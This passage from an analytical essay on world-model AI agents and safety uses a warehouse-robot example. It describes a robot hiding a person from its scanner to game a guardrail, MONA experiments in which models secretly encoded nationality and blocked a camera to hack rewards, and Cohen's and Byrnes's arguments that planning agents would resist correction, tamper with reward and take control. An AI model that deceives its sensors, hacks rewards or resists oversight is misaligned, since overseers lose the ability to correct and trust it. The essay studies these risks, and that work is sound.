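- model: how accurately the robot predicts where a person will walk;
- planning: whether those predictions lead it to rank a safe route above a dangerous one;
- behaviour: how often it hits somebody when it drives;
- operation: whether its alarms, emergency stops and software updates keep it safe over months of use.

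The survey finds that many studies establish a failure at the first two levels, but fewer trace it to an action and its consequences. It doesn't count how many works reach each level. Its table of nine representative tests has two entries for models, three for planning, three for behaviour and one for operation. The operation test checks recorded movements and decisions against written rules, rather than observing a system over months of use.

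One of the few direct results at the operational level comes from an experiment that used a world model as an alarm. The system reported a problem when the model's predictions stopped matching what happened, and this also worked on physical equipment. The experiment shows that a robot can detect a problem, but not that it can recover from one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found hardly any tests that follow a system through repeated software updates, although one update can change the predictions, the ranking of plans and the point at which an alarm goes off.

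Wang, Zhang and colleagues also record whether a study isolates the world model's contribution. The studies of simulated robots and software agents try to do this, but only in test environments. Waymo's crash figures come from real streets, but in the survey's terms they would be evidence about a whole system rather than its world model alone. None of the test resources in the survey measures all five of the following: the model's internal state, its ranking of alternatives, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update.

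Part of the reason is that a recording shows only what happened after the action the agent took. A world model is useful because it predicts what would have happened after other actions, and nobody can check those predictions against the recording. Researchers can repeat the situation with a more dangerous action in a simulator, but not with real people.

### An experiment that would isolate prediction

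An experiment to measure the value of prediction would keep the agent, the task and the computing time the same and change only the model. The warehouse robot could make simulated deliveries among simulated people in five versions:

| Version | What the robot predicts about people |
|---|---|
| Reactive | Nothing; it brakes when anything comes closer than a fixed distance |
| Discs | Everywhere each person could walk |
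| Paths | Where each person will probably walk |
| Exact | What the test simulator itself predicts |
| Scrambled | Probable paths taken from a different situation |

All five would have the same sensors, brakes and 0.5 m clearance limit. The four versions that predict would share one planner. The scrambled version would do as much computing as the one with real paths, so comparing them would separate the benefit of the predictions from the benefit of having a check at all. Zhao and colleagues used irrelevant text for the same purpose.

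The experimenters would run the test twice. In the first run, every planner would score the same number of plans, which measures how much the extra detail helps when computing time is unlimited. In the second, every planner would have 0.25 s per decision on the same computer. A model that takes 0.01 ms per prediction could score about 3,000 eight-step plans in that time, and one that takes 1 ms could score 31. If the detailed model does better in the first run but worse in the second, its predictions are better, but not by enough to make up for scoring fewer plans.

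Harm is comparable only between robots that do the same amount of work, since a robot can avoid all collisions by staying at its charger. The experimenters would therefore adjust how cautious each version is until all of them complete, say, 95% of their deliveries, and then count collisions and injuries per hour of driving. In some deliveries, people should step out from behind shelves. Others should involve pallets that could end up in front of a fire exit, and the simulation has to continue long after those deliveries to record any harm from the blocked exit.

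Apart from the exact version, no model should share code or training data with the simulator that judges it. As a further check, Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring a fixed set of plans from the same starting point in both the model and an independent simulator. Experimenters can then count the plans that the model accepted but that turn out to be dangerous in the simulator. This distinguishes a robot that predicted badly from one that predicted well but chose badly.

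A software version could use restorable copies of a computer system and compare the files before and after each task. Its reactive check could resemble the one in *OSGuard* (2026), in which a language model sees the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, then allows or blocks the action and briefly explains why. A predictive check with the same token budget would also predict the action's consequences. If the predictive check prevented no more damage than the reactive one at the same rate of completed tasks, much of the benefit that earlier studies found would be due to the extra tokens rather than the prediction.

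The main obstacle is the number of trials. Suppose the reactive robot hits somebody on 1% of deliveries and prediction halves that. Experimenters would need about 4,700 deliveries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If collisions were a thousand times rarer, the number would rise to about 4.7 million. Testing each version in the same situations would reduce these numbers, but rare accidents would still be practical to study only in simulation.

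## Does better prediction make an agent more dangerous?

In the tests so far, a world model mainly helped an agent achieve whatever its objective rewarded. LeCun's critics see this as the danger. If the objective is slightly wrong, an agent that predicts well is more likely to find a harmful way to satisfy it than one that predicts badly.

### A better model can find the loophole

Suppose the warehouse robot's guardrail relies on the laser scan. The robot gets one penalty point for each second of driving and, at every step, 100 points per metre of clearance below the required 0.5 m. As before, it can squeeze past somebody in 20 s, with 0.2 m too little clearance for two steps, or take a detour of 24 s. Squeezing past gives 20 + 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 60 penalty points and the detour gives 24, so the robot takes the detour.

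Now engineers improve the robot's model so that it also predicts how the load affects the scan. The planner finds that if the robot spends 2 s shifting a tall carton to the front, the carton will hide the person from the scanner. The robot then loses only 22 points by squeezing past, so it does. The old model would have predicted a loss of 62 points for the same plan because it ignored the carton's effect on the scan. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the new model correctly predicts that the penalty will never apply.

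In this example the error is in the objective, and a more accurate model makes the robot dangerous. A more accurate model would fix the problem if the planner were exploiting errors in the model instead. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They retell the story, probably invented, of a factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making masses of tiny, useless ones, then made huge, useless ones when the quota changed to weight. They expect the gap between the measure and the intention to matter more as agents get better at planning.

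### Why long plans are the main worry

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to LeCun's design in his 2023 post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun had suggested that the agent's hard-wired costs might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent with a cost for a low battery can predict that people might not recharge it.
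2. Plans in which it controls its own power supply therefore have a lower predicted cost than plans in which it depends on people.
3. The same applies to almost any goal, because staying switched on, having resources and keeping the goal unchanged are useful for most of them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
4. Deleting hunger, pain and curiosity from the design doesn't solve the problem, since an agent that wants to design a better solar cell has the same reasons to seek control.
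5. Such an agent would also have a reason to stop people from correcting its goal, so they might not be able to fix a mistake after discovering it.

Byrnes quotes Stuart Russell's summary of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell et al., *Science*, 2024) makes a related argument about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that choose between plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long time. The clearest example is an agent trained to maximise reward. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process, if it gets the chance.

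On the Center for AI Policy podcast, lead author Michael Cohen listed the assumptions behind an earlier version of this argument. He assumes that the agent can form theories about the world at least as well as people can, and that it gathers information when the benefit outweighs what it gives up. He also assumes that it doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would count as success, that it can test this idea without giving up much, and that some plan available to it would succeed in taking control. Cohen concludes that such an agent would probably take over, set its reward to the maximum, and then keep using resources to make an interruption less likely. Because the chance of interruption never reaches zero, the agent would always have a use for more resources, and he thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

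The conclusion depends on the assumptions. Cohen says that some long-term planning agents could in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build one reliably. The warehouse robot falls far short of the assumptions, since it plans one delivery at a time and has little information about anything beyond its aisles. The argument is about agents that have far broader knowledge and plan much further ahead.

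LeCun's case for prediction also depends on long horizons, because an agent must look months ahead to foresee delayed harms such as those from the blocked fire exit. But an agent that can look that far ahead can also foresee that somebody may switch it off. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent safer. A short horizon would rule out complicated schemes, but it would also prevent the agent from foreseeing the harms from the blocked fire exit.

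### A guardrail has to refer to something in the model

LeCun's design would prevent all this if its guardrail costs covered the right things. He suggests costs that would make an agent seek human company and find people's pain unpleasant, but describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might implement them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and engineers would then freeze it and install it as part of the cost.

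Byrnes's counterexample is an agent that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it constantly. The network might give this scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and zero for pain. Nobody rated a similar scene during training, so the scores could be almost anything, and the planner searches for scenes that score unusually well. The agent's critic, which estimates costs further ahead, has the same weakness with unfamiliar plans. Byrnes stresses that he is guessing at what LeCun meant, so the example counts against this implementation but doesn't show that all others would fail.

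Even with a correct definition of harm, engineers still have to connect it to the model's own representation of the world. A comment on Ivan Vendrov's post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that a learned world model may be a "shifting inscrutable mess" in which it is hard to point reliably to anything, including people. A physics engine stores a person's position in metres, but a latent state might consist of 200 numbers, none of them labelled "person". Engineers then have to train a second network to estimate the distance to the nearest person from those numbers.

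That second network can also go out of date if the world model keeps learning, because the meaning of the 200 numbers gradually changes. The distance estimates then drift even if the guardrail itself is unchanged. Hard-wiring the cost function doesn't prevent this, so engineers would have to freeze the part of the model that the guardrail reads or retest the guardrail after every update.

### What LeCun's replies answer

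LeCun thinks designers can build safety into an agent's objective. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design and "not by fine-tuning", which is how companies make language models safer. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of flying, which careful engineering and regulation keep low. He also argued, in a *Scientific American* article he co-wrote, that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. This is true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, whose agent seeks control only because it predicts that control will help it meet its objective.

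Building in the objective answers part of Cohen's argument. Cohen is mainly concerned with agents that learn from experience what earns reward, because they may conclude that they should secure the reward signal itself. LeCun's planner applies a fixed formula to predicted states, so a plan to overwrite the formula scores no better under that formula. The planner can still gain a lot by deceiving its sensors, as with the tall carton. The critic could also weaken the protection against overwriting if it learns to predict the cost module's output, because a disabled module would output no cost.

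LeCun's supporters can also say that such an agent is easier to inspect. Vendrov argues that people could read its intended plan and check it for catastrophic states before the agent acts. This would be an advantage over a model-free policy, which has no plan to read. But people would have to decode the latent states, and the planner would have to stay separate from the world model, which may not happen if engineers train all the parts together. In a comment on Vendrov's post, Byrnes calls interpretation "extraordinarily hard if not impossible" in this design, but thinks it would be even harder in others. He is moderately optimistic that the world model can remain a predictor without developing its own goals.

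The comparison with aircraft relies on engineers finding and fixing faults over time. That works for a warehouse robot, because a failed guardrail causes a local accident and engineers can fix it before the next shift. Cohen objects that an advanced agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is free to act. A testing method could then succeed for years and fail on the first agent that recognises it. Bengio and colleagues add that aviation keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, and that nobody can yet measure the risk from AI nearly as precisely. LeCun's reply therefore works for agents that people can still stop and repair after a failure, but it doesn't show how to get the first version right when they can't.

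Neither side has shown that the problem is unsolvable. Byrnes calls it open and urges LeCun to work on it, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture in response. Cohen and colleagues want governments to prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe.

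### Scientist AI: prediction without a goal

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the world model and removing the agent. Their Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the available data and weights each one by how well it fits and how simple it is. The second takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. The system has no goal to pursue in the world and outputs only a probability.

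Suppose the data fit two theories equally well, that a warehouse door leads to a cupboard or that it is a fire exit. If leaving a pallet there has no chance of causing harm if the door leads to a cupboard, but a 2% chance if it is a fire exit, the Scientist AI should put the probability of harm at 1%. A network trained in the usual way might settle on the cupboard theory and put it at zero.

The system could act as a safety filter for another agent, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a limit. Because safety instructions are ambiguous, Bengio and colleagues want the filter to block an action if it is too likely to break the instructions under even one plausible reading, which is stricter than averaging across readings. This would help with loopholes like the tall carton if one of the readings is about people rather than what the scanner registers.

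In this design the guard holds the trusted model of outcomes, although the agent may have its own. Bengio and colleagues say that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could get around it. They expect more computing power to make the guard safer, because its training has a single correct answer and more computation brings it closer to that answer. This argument assumes ideal training. So far, researchers have tried the proposed methods only on theories short enough for a small network to write. A guard can also still miss a theory that nobody has thought of. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a complete system.

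The drawback of the Scientist AI is that it doesn't get things done by itself. People can ask it which experiment would be most informative, but somebody else has to carry it out. The restriction would also be easy to undo. A short program could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and report the result back, which would turn the two together into a planner with an excellent world model. Bengio and colleagues suggest having another copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, and say that laws and treaties are needed too. Bengio, whose organisation LawZero is developing the idea, told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

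A prediction can affect the world even if the system making it has no goal. A published election forecast may change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. To avoid this, designers could have the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

### MONA: foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach, in which the agent still acts but training no longer rewards it for what happens later. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise

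r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step and γ discounts later ones. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, maximises only

r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the current action will be in the long run. The overseer has to judge the action before seeing its results.

The method targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent earns reward in an unwanted way by combining steps that wouldn't work on their own. The Google DeepMind team built three small settings where such hacks were possible.

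| Setting | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and poor programs | Better programs, though a lower score in training |
| A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text | Summaries that secretly conveyed nationality | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
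| A simulated agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera | The agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | The agent pushed in one box, as intended |

The camera setting is the simplest example. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, and the run ends when the camera sees a box go in. Blocking the camera with a box earns nothing immediately, but ordinary training teaches the agent to do it because it makes a second point possible later. Under MONA, the agent would learn to block the camera only if the overseer approved of it. Even when the team added a lot of noise to the overseer's judgement, they could find a training horizon, sometimes longer than one step, at which the agent did well without cheating.

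In the team's invented loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and then decided by the tone. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions got much worse, while the MONA model's hardly changed. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but that probably wasn't why the model hid nationality in the tone, because it still did so in a run where the team accidentally rewarded such mentions.

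Another experiment based approval on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The secret use of nationality returned, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. So the overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible rather than simply reward steps that turn out well.

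These are small experiments with two-step tasks and a toy grid. In the programming task, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected test answers. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for those of early 2025.

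With MONA, the overseer must supply the model of outcomes. The agent may know what will happen later, but like the agents with immediate goals in the earlier theorem, it doesn't need to. If the warehouse robot learned this way, the overseer would have to penalize it for keeping its speed when somebody is 3.1 m away, because the collision comes several steps later. An overseer who doesn't think of fires would approve of leaving the pallet in front of the exit. MONA therefore guards against plans that an overseer would reject, but not against harms the overseer doesn't foresee.

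Training an agent with MONA sacrifices its ability to discover good plans that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have learned it.

### Ignorance or indifference?

LeCun and his critics both accept that an agent can do harm without anybody intending it, but they disagree about the main cause. LeCun emphasises that today's agents don't know what their actions will lead to. Bengio and colleagues write that an agent may not know that it is acting against people's wishes, or "may realize and simply not care". An agent without feelings can be indifferent in this sense if the harm has no weight in what it maximises.

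Some kinds of indifference are useful. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it gets before the door opens. It might understand how its actions affect the whole world, but it "wouldn't care" about what happens after that, so it would have no reason to plan a takeover. The same indifference would give it no reason to avoid harming people outside after the door opens. MONA relies on a similar indifference to later rewards, which is why it needs an overseer to look ahead.

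Researchers can test which cause matters more by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the agent was ignorant | If the agent was indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it accurately what its action will do | Less harm | About the same |
| Improve its world model only | Less harm | The same or more |
| Add a correct guardrail cost only | Little change | Less harm |

Existing results suggest that both ignorance and indifference cause accidents. The simulated car that drove into a slippery zone crashed out of ignorance, because its model was wrong. DreamerV3 had a world model but skidded constantly, while a similar agent with a limit on skidding skidded less, which fits indifference. In the software tests by Zhao and colleagues, predictions that agents were free to ignore made almost no difference on average, which also suggests that information alone often isn't enough. I expect indifference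 to account for a growing share of the harm as world models improve, because better prediction removes only the accidents that come from ignorance.

The Claude incidents are harder to classify. Missing information explains part of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. Claude Mythos 5 said it believed it was in a simulation, which also looks like ignorance. But Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning that let the model continue with its task, so the ignorance came from pursuing the task.

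When an agent takes a harmful action, an experiment could test whether it failed to predict the harm or explained away the evidence for it. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the model the same evidence but no task to finish, and ask it what the next action would do. If the fresh copy also failed to predict the harm, better prediction would be the natural remedy. If only the fresh copy predicted the harm, a better world model might not help, because the copy doing the task could explain away the better predictions too. The researchers would still have to rule out that either copy had recognised the test and changed its response.
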